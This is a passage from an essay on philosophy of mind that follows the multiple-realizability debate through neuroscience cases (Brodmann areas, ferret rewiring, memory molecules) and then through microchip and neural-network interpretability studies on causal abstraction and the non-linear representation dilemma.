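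As a remedy, Eliasmith proposed that theorists set limits on time and complexity "within which a system must fall to count as cognitive", but he gave no figures. He called this Kolmogorov equivalence, although Kolmogorov complexity measures program length, which wouldn't exclude Intel Alan.

It is hard to see where the figures would come from. Newell derived his limit of about a hundred steps from the speed of neurons, but he was writing about people. Applying the same limit to every possible mind would exclude slow-thinking extraterrestrials just for being unlike us, which is the chauvinism that functionalists complained about.

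The right time limit also depends on a system's surroundings. Eliasmith's example was a machine for catching baseballs, which has to go through its states before the ball arrives. A slower machine could catch a slower ball, and Intel Alan would be safe on a planet where foes took a week to cross a field. Chalmers would probably treat speed as he treats knowledge, which depends partly on the mind and partly on its environment. He could then say that Intel Alan has the same mental equipment in both places and only its surroundings differ, whereas on Eliasmith's view it might count as cognitive in one place and not in the other. Timing the machine wouldn't show which view is right, because both philosophers would predict the same times.

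A time limit is more useful for a particular ability. The claim "Anything that runs *T* and answers within a second can avoid its enemies here" applies to every kind of hardware, and one machine that ran *T*, answered within a second and got caught would refute it. Eliasmith's limits are therefore compatible with multiple realizability, as long as more than one material is fast enough.

Eliasmith's argument is strongest against theorists who say only that two systems are Turing equivalent, without specifying the states, the steps or the time allowed. It is much weaker against multiple realizability itself, because biologists can investigate whether bees and people share a kind of memory without having a machine table for either.

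## The search for real cases in brains and animals (1999–2025)

Putnam predicted that a mammal and an octopus could share a mental state without sharing a brain state, but he hadn't compared any brains. In the late 1990s several philosophers began to ask what neuroscientists had found by comparing them. They were mostly asking about multiple realization, the claim that a mental state actually occurs in physically different systems. Multiple realizability is the weaker claim that this could happen.

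### Why neuroscientists study monkeys

Neuroscientists often study other animals to understand people. Bechtel and Mundale, in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), argued that this would be a poor method if the same mental function had different hardware in different species. They developed the argument in a longer article of the same title (1999), which became the starting point for most of the later debate.

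One of their examples was Korbinian Brodmann, who in the early twentieth century divided the surface of the human brain into 47 areas based on the types of cells he saw and the thickness of their layers. He examined 55 species of mammals and gave an area the same number wherever he thought he had found it again. Neuroscientists still use his numbers.

In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used studies of brain damage in monkeys to distinguish two pathways for vision. One deals with what an object is, and monkeys with damage to the other could not use a landmark to choose the right location. Bechtel and Mundale thought nobody would have proposed this division from behavior alone. Later work showed that the pathways are less separate than first thought, but psychologists had still learned something about human vision from monkey anatomy.

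This is good evidence that people and monkeys see in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about minds in general, because people and monkeys inherited their visual systems from a common ancestor. For this reason, the philosopher Sungsu Kim objected in 2002 that Bechtel and Mundale had used the wrong sort of evidence. Traits that evolved independently are a better test, because their ancestry doesn't guarantee that they will be alike.

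Showing that a function always occurs in the same brain area doesn't settle how many kinds of hardware could perform it. The Brains Blog's *Brain lesions and multiple realization* points out that there could be many ways to put nerve cells together into a region that does what the main visual area does.

### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale also tried to explain why multiple realizability seems so obvious. They thought philosophers had described minds in broad terms and brains in detail. A person and an octopus are both "hungry" if hunger just means looking for food. But they look for different foods in different ways, so under a more detailed description they would have different kinds of hunger. Similarly, their brains might have something in common when described broadly, but would not when described in detail.

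| Description of hunger | Description of the brain | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| coarse | coarse | same hunger, same brain state |
| fine | fine | different hunger, different brain states |
| coarse | fine | same hunger, different brain states |

Only the last row looks like multiple realization, and Bechtel and Mundale thought it looked that way because the level of detail changed halfway through the comparison.

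That complaint is fair for the octopus but doesn't hold in general. The relay and the water valve both follow the parity checker's table exactly, so nobody has to describe their behavior loosely to make them match. Their speeds may differ, but an engineer could give them the same clock.

It is also unclear what it means to describe a mind and a brain at the same level of detail. The Brains Blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* notes that psychologists can go from vision to color vision to normal three-color vision, each more specific than the last. It is much harder to say which description of neurons is as specific as "color vision". Without a way to match the two scales, either side can accuse the other of choosing the wrong level.

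### Shapiro's corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro made a different objection in 2000. Two corkscrews that differ only in color aren't two ways of making a corkscrew, because color has nothing to do with removing corks. Shapiro thought the same was true of an aluminum corkscrew and a steel one, because both metals are rigid enough for the job.

But if two devices really do work differently, like a corkscrew and a pump that forces the cork out with air, there may be little to say about both except that they remove corks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro called such generalizations "numbingly dull" and doubted that a science needs a category that supports no better ones.

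Defenders of multiple realization therefore face a dilemma. If two systems share the properties that matter to their function, they aren't different realizations. If they don't share those properties, few or no interesting laws cover both, so there is little reason to count them as one kind.

The dilemma applies even to the parity checker. Shapiro could say that the relay and the valve work the same way, since each has two stable states and switches between them at every signal. By that standard, they would count as one realization in two materials.

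But a functionalist could accept this without giving up much. Functionalists wanted to know whether water and silicon could support the same mental state, and a yes would satisfy them whether or not philosophers called it multiple realization. Shared laws can also be interesting. Someone who had never seen the program might be surprised that the times the water and silicon adders take grow in the same proportion.

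Carl Gillett replied to Shapiro in 2003 that scientists explain a thing's properties by the properties of its parts. Shapiro compared whole corkscrews, one aluminum and one steel, and found them equally rigid. Gillett would also ask what makes each one rigid, and the answer involves different atoms with different bonds. On this view, aluminum and steel are different realizations after all.

Kenneth Aizawa, who often worked with Gillett, later described cases in which one difference compensates for another. A wire is a simple illustration. Its electrical resistance *R* depends on its length *L*, its cross-section *A* and a constant *ρ* for the material:

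*R* = *ρL*/*A*

A copper wire 10 meters long with a cross-section of 1 square millimeter has a resistance of about 0.17 ohms. A copper wire twice as long with twice the cross-section has exactly the same resistance, even though length and thickness both affect resistance. The two wires are a counterexample to the claim that relevant differences in hardware must produce differences in function. Shapiro could still say that both wires resist current in the same way, so it is less clear that the example resolves the other half of the dilemma.

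### Four conditions for a real case

Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned these worries into a test, first in 2012 and then in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). In simplified form, it has four conditions:

1. Psychologists put the two systems in the same category.
2. Neuroscientists put them in different categories.
3. The features that lead neuroscientists to separate them help to produce the function they share.
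4. The difference in hardware goes beyond whatever differences there are in how the two systems perform.

The third condition excludes corkscrews that differ only in color. The fourth excludes cases in which the hardware differs only as much as the performance does, such as two eyes that differ in their light-sensitive chemicals and therefore respond to different colors. Polger and Shapiro wanted systems that were "differently the same", meaning that they do the same thing in different ways.

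Other philosophers had already used differences in performance to dismiss some well-known cases. Despite the similarity Putnam had noted between octopus and primate eyes, Mark Couch pointed out in 2004 that they have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently. As a result, they respond to different light and at different speeds, so Couch denied that they have the same function.

The four conditions are stricter than the everyday idea that two things can do the same job, but they don't always give a clear answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Polger and Shapiro used them in 2012 to reject a popular example of multiple realization, camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects. In 2016 they accepted it as genuine. Since Polger and Shapiro devised the test themselves and still reached opposite verdicts, the result must depend heavily on how they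 describe what an eye does.

### The ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

In the most discussed experiment in this debate, researchers at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibers from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that normally relays signals from the ear. Signals from the eye then traveled on to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that normally handles sound.

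The ferrets' auditory cortex responded to light, but this didn't show whether the animals treated the signals as light or as sound. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000). As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, they rewired only one half of each ferret's brain. They then trained the ferret to go one way when it heard a sound and the other way when a light appeared where the normal half of its brain would process it.

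Finally, the researchers showed a light to the rewired half of the brain. The ferrets went to the side they had learned for light, whereas a ferret that took the signal for a sound should have gone to the sound side. They treated the signal as light, though this doesn't prove that it looked to them as it would to other ferrets.

The rewired ferrets could also tell apart striped patterns of different widths, but they couldn't make out stripes as fine as the normal visual pathway can resolve.

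In normal visual cortex, neurons that respond most strongly to edges at the same angle are grouped together. A companion study, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur's *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found similar groups in the rewired auditory cortex, though they formed a less orderly map.

A proponent of multiple realization can say that normal and rewired ferrets both see, but with different parts of the brain. Mriganka Sur, who worked on both studies, told Reuters that other areas could take over from visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (Bioprocess Online, 2000).

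Polger and Shapiro denied that the ferrets were a real case. Here is how the four conditions apply to them:

| Condition | Rewired and normal ferrets |
|---|---|
| Same psychological category | yes if the category is "seeing", no if it is "seeing this sharply" |
| Different neural category | partly, since the rewired auditory cortex came to resemble visual cortex |
| Neural difference helps to produce the shared function | doubtful, since the features that help the ferrets see may be the ones that resemble visual cortex |
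| Neural difference goes beyond the difference in performance | no, according to Polger and Shapiro |

Shapiro had made the point about performance in 2008, when he thought the differences between the ferrets' brains "explain nothing more than differences in ferret visual properties". The rewired ferrets had an unusual cortex and saw badly, as someone with a misshapen lens does.

Low acuity alone shouldn't settle the matter, since nearsighted people can see. The orientation groups are a more serious problem for using the ferrets to support multiple realization. If auditory cortex could support sight only by becoming more like visual cortex, the experiment suggests that seeing requires a particular kind of organization. But that organization appeared in tissue that normally does something else, so the experiment also counts against the idea that only one part of the brain can support vision.

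If the rewired ferrets had seen as sharply as normal ones, but with neurons organized in a completely different way, Polger and Shapiro would have found the result much harder to explain. The experiment could have produced that result and didn't, which makes it a better test than a thought experiment, even though it doesn't settle the dispute.

Living things often keep a function going after damage or changes to the mechanism behind it. Mazviita Chirimuuta suspected that the test's fourth condition would exclude many such cases, and that a definition that excluded them might miss something important about organisms. Polger and Shapiro replied that biologists can usefully group things by function without showing that the function is multiply realized.

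### Aizawa and Gillett find it everywhere

Aizawa and Gillett thought critics were looking for something too rare. In 2009 they argued for "massive multiple realization" at every level, from the proteins in neurons to human thought and social life. Their main example was vision. The light-sensitive proteins in the eye vary from person to person, even among people with normal color vision, so they argued that these people have the same ability but different hardware for it.

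Polger and Shapiro answered that people whose proteins differ also see colors slightly differently. The variation in the proteins therefore matches the variation in color vision, so the case fails their fourth condition. This reply works if psychologists care about those small differences. If psychologists only want to know why people can distinguish red from green, they would naturally treat the slightly different proteins as different ways of doing so.

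When scientists find that one ability has several mechanisms, they must either keep the single category or split it into one for each mechanism. Aizawa and Gillett argued in 2011 that psychologists do both, depending on what they want to explain. In their view, even memory, which researchers have split into several types, was not a simple case of dropping the old category.

Memory also shows that the answer can depend on the scale at which brains are compared. Different species use very different brain structures for memory, but John Bickle argued in 2003 that they share a mechanism at the molecular level. In flies, sea slugs and mice, the same chain of chemical signals helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones. By altering one protein in the chain, experimenters produced animals that could still form short-term memories but couldn't make them last.

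Aizawa replied in 2007 that the proteins in this chain, and the genes that code for them, also differ between species. Both were right about the chemistry, since flies and mice share the chain of signals but differ in the molecules that make it up. Their brain structures differ too. Whether they have the same hardware for lasting memory depends on which of these facts matters to the function, and the word "hardware" doesn't specify which.

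In 2010 Carrie Figdor looked for cases within a single species. She pointed to brain scans in which different people used different areas for the same task, or one person used different areas on different occasions. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different structures can perform the same function. Some of her cases were not multiple realization, but she thought there were enough good ones to make it a live hypothesis. Bechtel and Mundale had drawn the opposite lesson from brain scans, because researchers often average results from many people and would find nothing if everyone's brain worked differently. But an average can show what most people share while hiding a minority who do the task another way.

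### What a search on Earth can refute

These studies can refute claims that specify the hardware. If researchers found that octopuses feel pain without any of the brain mechanisms that produce it in mammals, pain would not be identical to any of those mechanisms. If they examined many mental abilities in many distantly related animals and found that each ability always had the same mechanism, that would count against the claim that multiple realization is common on Earth.

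A failed search for real cases is much weaker evidence about what is possible than about what exists. No animal has flown with a propeller, but that was a poor reason to doubt that propellers could work. Living things have evolved with only some of the possible materials, and all known animals inherited their cells from common ancestors.

Umut Baysan complained in 2018 that Polger and Shapiro had neglected possible cases. They replied that claims about possibility also need evidence, and that the best evidence would be plenty of actual cases, which they hadn't found. They are right that imagining a silicon mind doesn't show that one could exist. But the lack of actual cases among animals is only weak evidence against silicon minds, because no animal has a silicon brain.

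Baysan also thought the debate was uneven, because functionalists had to defend a claim about all mental states while Polger and Shapiro needed only some mental states to be brain states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misreading, since Polger and Shapiro asked whether the best overall account of the mind makes substantial use of such identities. Even so, Ronald Endicott had noted in 2017 that they gave few examples of these identities, if any. Without examples, the claim that some mental state is a brain state is hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that no mental state is one.

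Nor would a confirmed case establish the universality assumption, which covers every kind of hardware and not just two kinds of ferret cortex.

### Why the idea survived its critics

Most philosophers went on believing in multiple realizability anyway. In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), Polger and Shapiro suggested that this is because people assume the mind is a computer program and know that a program can run on different machines.

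Polger and Shapiro questioned both steps. Neuroscientists use computational models of the brain, but a model can be useful without being literally true, as when a physicist treats a slope as frictionless. Even if the brain does compute, its computations might require a specific kind of hardware.

They traced part of the confusion to the word "abstract". A Turing machine with an endless tape is an abstract object, like a perfect circle, and nothing physical can be identical to it. A computer on a desk is a physical object that we can describe abstractly by leaving out details. Describing something this way doesn't create new ways to build it, just as calling water "the stuff that fills the oceans" doesn't make water multiply realizable.

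Polger and Shapiro applied the same point to Piccinini's account, which holds that computation is "medium independent" because its rules depend only on certain differences between physical states, such as how often neurons fire. They replied that every causal explanation leaves out some physical properties. A process may work the same whatever the color of its parts, yet still need parts that only one material can provide.

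They also thought Gresham's law was an awkward example for Fodor. Bad money drives out good because people spend worn or shaved coins and keep the heavy ones, so the metal matters. Fodor could answer that people can shave both gold and silver. But the law would not hold for a currency that nobody could wear down or debase, so it does restrict the hardware.

The argument shows that "the brain computes" doesn't imply "its computations can run on anything", but it doesn't show that they can run only on brains. To settle that for the computations behind human thought, someone would have to build a machine that performs them or explain why no such machine could work.

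### Does deep learning supply a real case?

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) thought engineers might be close to building a real case of multiple realization. Deep neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting connections between many layers of simple units, can recognize objects and use language. McGrath and Russin called them the most plausible human-made realizations of sophisticated mental abilities so far.

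These networks easily meet Polger and Shapiro's second condition, since a neuroscientist can readily tell a computer chip from a brain. The first condition is harder to meet. Polger and Shapiro insisted that matching behavior doesn't prove that two systems have the same psychological function, and McGrath and Russin agreed that a conclusive case would take more technical and philosophical work.

The networks are a problem for Bechtel and Mundale, who had said that animals with the same mental function share a brain area because neuroscientists identify areas partly by function. A chip might perform the planning and control that people carry out with the prefrontal cortex. If the chip doesn't count as having a prefrontal cortex, it looks like a case of multiple realization. If it does, "prefrontal cortex" has become the name of a function that, as Putnam held, neurons and silicon can both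 perform.

McGrath and Russin also found a flaw in Bechtel and Mundale's original argument. Bechtel and Mundale had reasoned that if mental states were multiply realized, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology. Since neuroscience is clearly relevant, they concluded that mental states aren't multiply realized. But the first premise is false, as a game of chess shows.

People can play chess with plastic pieces, with coconuts or on a screen. Someone who doesn't know the rules can still learn something about them from a particular set. In a plastic set, the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move in the same way. This clue is useful even though a set of coconuts might lack it. Psychologists can learn about the mind from neurons in the same way, even if other hardware could support the same mind.

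### "Mere implementation"

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had relied on the same mistaken step in 1988, for the opposite purpose. They were defending the language of thought, the theory that people think by manipulating sentence-like representations according to rules. When neural networks seemed to work without sentences or rules, they replied that such networks could at best show how the brain implements the language of thought, and that psychologists need not be concerned with the implementation.

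Like Churchland's alchemist, a defender could then dismiss almost any discovery as a detail of the hardware.

McGrath and Russin answered that an implementation of a theory isn't always a "mere" implementation. Researchers have reconstructed the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of language models. If a model does use that structure, this doesn't refute linguists, but it lets them study which operations the model uses and how it learned them. Most psychological theories don't specify these details, so a working implementation can show that part of a theory needs revision.

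Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, went further and argued that evidence about the brain can refute the theory. The classical version of the theory says that the brain processes digital symbols, as an ordinary computer does. To do this, the brain needs suitably organized components that store and process the symbols. Piccinini compares this architecture to Pylyshyn's functional architecture and places it between the program and the physical material.

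An engineer can build logic gates from vacuum tubes, relays or integrated circuits. But if a device has nothing that works as a logic gate, it can't have the architecture of an ordinary digital computer or run programs that need that architecture. In the same way, if the brain has no components that could store and process digital symbols, the classical theory is false. Piccinini argued that the brain has no such components, because neurons encode information in a nondigital form. He thought the language of thought could survive in a nonclassical form, in which some neural representations have a language-like structure without being digital.

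Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's paper both objected that, since one type of computer can imitate another in software, large groups of nondigital neurons might together behave like a digital machine. Piccinini replied that such software imitation needs stored instructions, memory addresses and separate processors, which he thinks the brain lacks.

That answers anyone who has a conventional emulator in mind, but one of the readers had suggested a looser arrangement, in which the activity of many neurons settles into distinct patterns that follow one another as the symbols in a digital program do. Piccinini himself accepts that people can follow any list of instructions they can memorize, so nondigital neurons can evidently support some rule-following. Ruling out digital neurons therefore isn't enough to rule out digital thought. But the objection also commits the classical theorist to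 a claim about the brain. If groups of neurons hold the symbols, a change from one symbol to another should show up as a change from one stable pattern of activity to another, which researchers can look for.

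## Tests on a microchip and on neural networks (2017–2026)

Neuroscientists can record only a small share of a brain's neurons at once, so a theorist whose mapping fails can always say that the relevant neurons weren't recorded. Researchers can read and change the state of every part of a computer chip or an artificial neural network, so that excuse doesn't apply there. Since 2017 several groups have used such systems to find out how much complete access to the hardware helps.

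### Looking for Donkey Kong in a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every one. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behavior, and analyzed the chip the way neuroscientists analyze brains.

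One common method is to see what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped only one or two games in the remaining 385. It would be wrong to call any of these 385 "Donkey Kong transistors", because they belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that are not specific to that game.

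The other methods also found patterns, but engineers know how the chip works and could see how little the patterns explained:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | several "types" of transistor | there is only one physical type |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | strong relationships for a few transistors | the five examples shown don't directly control brightness |
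| Average the activity in each region | rhythms much like those in brains | the rhythms are by-products |
| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | no influence of the accumulator on the registers in Pitfall | the accumulator does influence them |
| Summarize all the activity in six signals | signals that track the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

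The processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. None of the methods revealed this cycle, which engineering students learn early on.

Part of the difficulty was the choice of behavior. The same chip runs all three games, and the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall is in the program in memory, so nobody could find it in the wiring. Jonas and Kording also thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, although neuroscientists can rarely get a brain to do that.

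The larger problem was that they searched for patterns without a hypothesis about what the chip computes. They thought a hypothesis about the right structure would be "reasonably easy to test". For example, a researcher who suspects that a group of transistors adds two binary digits can set both inputs to 1 and check for a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1. So the study isn't evidence that computational claims about known hardware are untestable. It does suggest that even perfect recordings won't show a theorist which claim to test.

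### Swapping a value between two runs

Researchers who study neural networks often start with a hypothesis. They can test it with causal abstraction, which involves checking whether changes inside the network have the same effects as matching changes inside the proposed algorithm. The network is a program running on ordinary chips, but in these tests researchers treat its units as the hardware. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define implementation.

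Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of items and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because both pairs match. It is also "yes" for a diamond and a square next to a smile and a frown, because neither pair matches. It is "no" if only one pair matches. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

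1. Find out whether the first pair matches.
2. Find out whether the second pair matches.
3. Answer "yes" if the results of steps 1 and 2 are the same.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that does this for numbers. Its first layer works out how far apart the numbers in each pair are. Call these distances *d*₁ and *d*₂. Two units hold each distance, one for when the first number is larger and one for when the second is. The rest of the network in effect calculates

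*y* = |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂)

and the answer is "yes" if *y* is zero or less. Here are three runs:

| Numbers | *d*₁ | *d*₂ | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 and 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 5, 3 and 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1.97 | yes |
| 5, 5 and 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |

The network could give the right answers without following the three steps. To test whether it follows them, we can run it on 5, 5 and 2, 1, where the answer is "no", and on 5, 3 and 2, 2, then copy the result of step 1 from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, this changes "the first pair matches" to "the first pair doesn't match". Neither pair then matches, so the answer should change to "yes". In the network, copying the values of the two units that hold *d*₁ changes the distance from 0 to 2, *y* falls to −1.97, and the answer changes to "yes" as predicted.

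Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. On a yes-or-no puzzle with balanced answers, guessing would score about 50 percent. The test checks counterfactuals, which were missing from Putnam's rock example, and it assigns different steps of the algorithm to different parts of the network, as Chalmers required in his reply to Putnam.

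Trained networks rarely keep an intermediate result in its own group of units. In 2024 Geiger and other colleagues couldn't find a group of units that held the result of step 1 in a network trained on this puzzle, but they found the result after rotating the network's coordinates. Suppose two units have activities *u* and *v*, and neither reveals whether the pair matches, but *u* + *v* does. An experimenter can describe the units by *u* + *v* and *u* − *v* instead, swap the sum, leave the difference alone, and convert back to *u* and *v*. This mapping is linear, since it only adds and scales activities. A nonlinear mapping can use any reversible formula, which gives the experimenter much more freedom to match the network to the algorithm.

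### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many explanations of a network could pass tests like these. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The parity checker computes the same function when it has two signals.

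There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on their network and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

They also worked in the opposite direction, by looking for parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. The units in each part could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations, most of which contradict one another.

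As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each do the work of those layers.

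These numbers are high partly because XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few tests of each explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. An explanation can also still fail if it treats a unit as a gate but the unit responds the same way to inputs that the gate should distinguish.

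But the results do mean that passing the test doesn't show which program a network runs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats mappings as generally not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located.

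Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different things but make the same predictions. It matters more to a psychologist who wants to know which steps a person goes through.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If the mapping can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

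1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as finite strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always put each layer of the network in different states.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some state of that layer would produce that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

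The second assumption serves much the same purpose as the assumption that Putnam's rock never repeats a state. It ensures that a layer's state always identifies the input, so a mapping can label that state with whatever value the algorithm would have reached by then. After a swap, the labels may form a combination that never occurs in a normal run. The mapping can convert this combination into any unused state, and the third assumption guarantees that some states lead to the required output. The fifth assumption covers runs without swaps.

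The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could find such a mapping, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. Their nonlinear mappings were neural networks with up to ten layers. They first tested small networks, with three layers of 16 units, on the puzzle about pairs, and then tested language models from the Pythia family.

The language models had to predict a name. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then describes Kristi giving something to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

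| Network | Task | Mapping | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| small, trained | pairs | linear | much lower in the third layer than before it |
| small, trained | pairs | nonlinear | nearly perfect in every layer |
| small, untrained | pairs | nonlinear | over 80 percent |
| language models, untrained | names | nonlinear | 100 percent |
| largest language model, fully trained | names | linear | nearly perfect |

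An untrained network's connections are random, so it has learned nothing about pairs or names. The largest model, with 410 million adjustable numbers, began to get the names right only after about 3,000 steps of training. The most flexible mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. A linear mapping came close only once training was complete, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task.

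The exception was an algorithm that copies the first of the four items and then works out the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of mapping, even though the theorem implies that a perfect mapping should exist.

To find out why, Sutter and colleagues compared the network's states for 1,280,000 inputs. No two were the same, so information about the first item wasn't lost. But when inputs agreed on which pairs matched, their states could be extremely close together, which made the items hard to tell apart. A nonlinear mapping could score over 99 percent on 1,000 training examples, presumably by memorizing them, but no more than 55 percent on the full training set. A researcher with a limited mapping therefore has less freedom to fit an algorithm to a network than the theorem suggests.

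### How can an untrained model get full marks?

The 100 percent score is puzzling for another reason. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, and an untrained language model doesn't.

This is because the score covers only runs with a swap. The mapping was trained on a million swaps, so it can convert each one into a state that makes the model output the right name. Without a swap, the mapping converts the state and then converts it back, so the model runs as it would without the mapping and fails the task.

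One can easily refute the claim that the untrained model implements the algorithm by giving the model the text and reading the name it outputs. Sutter and colleagues' definition also requires correct outputs without a swap. Their experiments are more a reason for caution about the score than proof that random networks run the algorithm.

If a network solves the task and meets the other four assumptions, it implements every algorithm for that task under some mapping. A claim about its internal steps can then be wrong only if its answers are wrong. Any two such networks would count as using the same steps, which removes the difference between weak and strong equivalence that Pylyshyn cared about.

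Restricting the mapping brings the difference back, as another of Sutter and colleagues' experiments illustrates. Let *p*, *q* and *r* say whether each of three pairs of items matches. The formulas "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" and "*q* and (*p* or *r*)" always give the same answer, but they go through different intermediate steps. The researchers trained some networks to use the steps of one formula and some to use those of the other, so they knew the right explanation in advance. These were the scores in the networks' second layer:

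| Steps the network learned | Mapping | Score for "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)" | Score for "*q* and (*p* or *r*)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*) | linear | about 100 percent | about 75 percent |
| *q* and (*p* or *r*) | linear | about 65 percent | about 100 percent |
| either | nonlinear | nearly 100 percent | nearly 100 percent |

With a linear mapping, the wrong explanation failed both times. But this case favored linear mappings, because training had forced the networks to keep each step's result in particular units, where a linear mapping was bound to find it. Networks trained without that constraint may store information in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of an activity pattern encodes the symbol, and the pattern's size encodes the symbol's position. Researchers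 who allow only linear mappings could reject a true claim about such a network.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear mappings may miss what a network does, while unrestricted ones can fit anything. Sutter and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose a point between the two.

### Predicting what happens with new names

Geiger and colleagues replied that the theorem is less damaging than it seems. They accepted that a free mapping is enough for implementation, because someone who has the mapping can change any step of the algorithm and get the predicted result, which is real control over the network. But they said that some true claims about implementation explain nothing.

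They illustrate this with an odd circuit for the puzzle about pairs. One part determines whether the first pair matches, and another works out the final answer from all four items at once. No part determines whether the second pair matches, but a mapping can define that step as whether the outputs of the two parts agree, because they agree exactly when the second pair matches. Under this mapping, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. However, to change the result of step 1 without changing the result of step 2, an experimenter has to rewire the part that works out the final answer. Geiger and colleagues count this as implementation, but they see why someone might not want to explain a child's success this way.

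They think a good explanation should predict what a system will do in cases nobody has tried. A child who really uses the three steps on shapes and faces should also manage shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell "up" from "down". If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and others that used linear mappings to find meaningful variables in language models, and used those variables to help predict the models' behavior on new versions of a task. For example, a model that could judge whether a price lay between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira.

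They also point out that Sutter and colleagues found the required mappings hard to learn. This was true for the algorithm that copies the first item, but not for the name task, where the mappings reached 100 percent on untrained models.

A further experiment by Sutter and colleagues better supports the reply. They trained mappings on one set of names and tested them on names that were not in that set. On the untrained model, even the most complex mapping now failed. On the fully trained model, the nonlinear mapping remained perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. Requiring the mappings to predict new cases therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without excluding nonlinear mappings.

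As with Putnam's rock, a claim about implementation is falsifiable only if the theorist specifies the mapping. A specified mapping can fail on the next set of names, but if the network gives the right answers, it is almost impossible to refute the claim that some mapping works. A particular mapping is enough for most scientists, but a defender of the universality assumption needs strict conditions on what counts as implementation. If any mapping counts, the assumption would attribute the same cognition to every large network that solves the task, however it does so.

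Geiger and colleagues don't say which mappings to allow, and they expect the answer to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. That is sensible, but it means a theorist whose theory fails with linear mappings can switch to nonlinear ones, unless each new mapping must be tested on new data.

### A carry that the sums don't need

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues described in *Parasite Features* how even a linear mapping can mislead, by joining two unrelated directions in a network's activity and making them look like one working part.

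They began with a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent language model writes "the woman is", so it doesn't follow this rule. But its activity may differ between masculine and feminine subjects along one direction, and another direction may push it toward "is" or "are".

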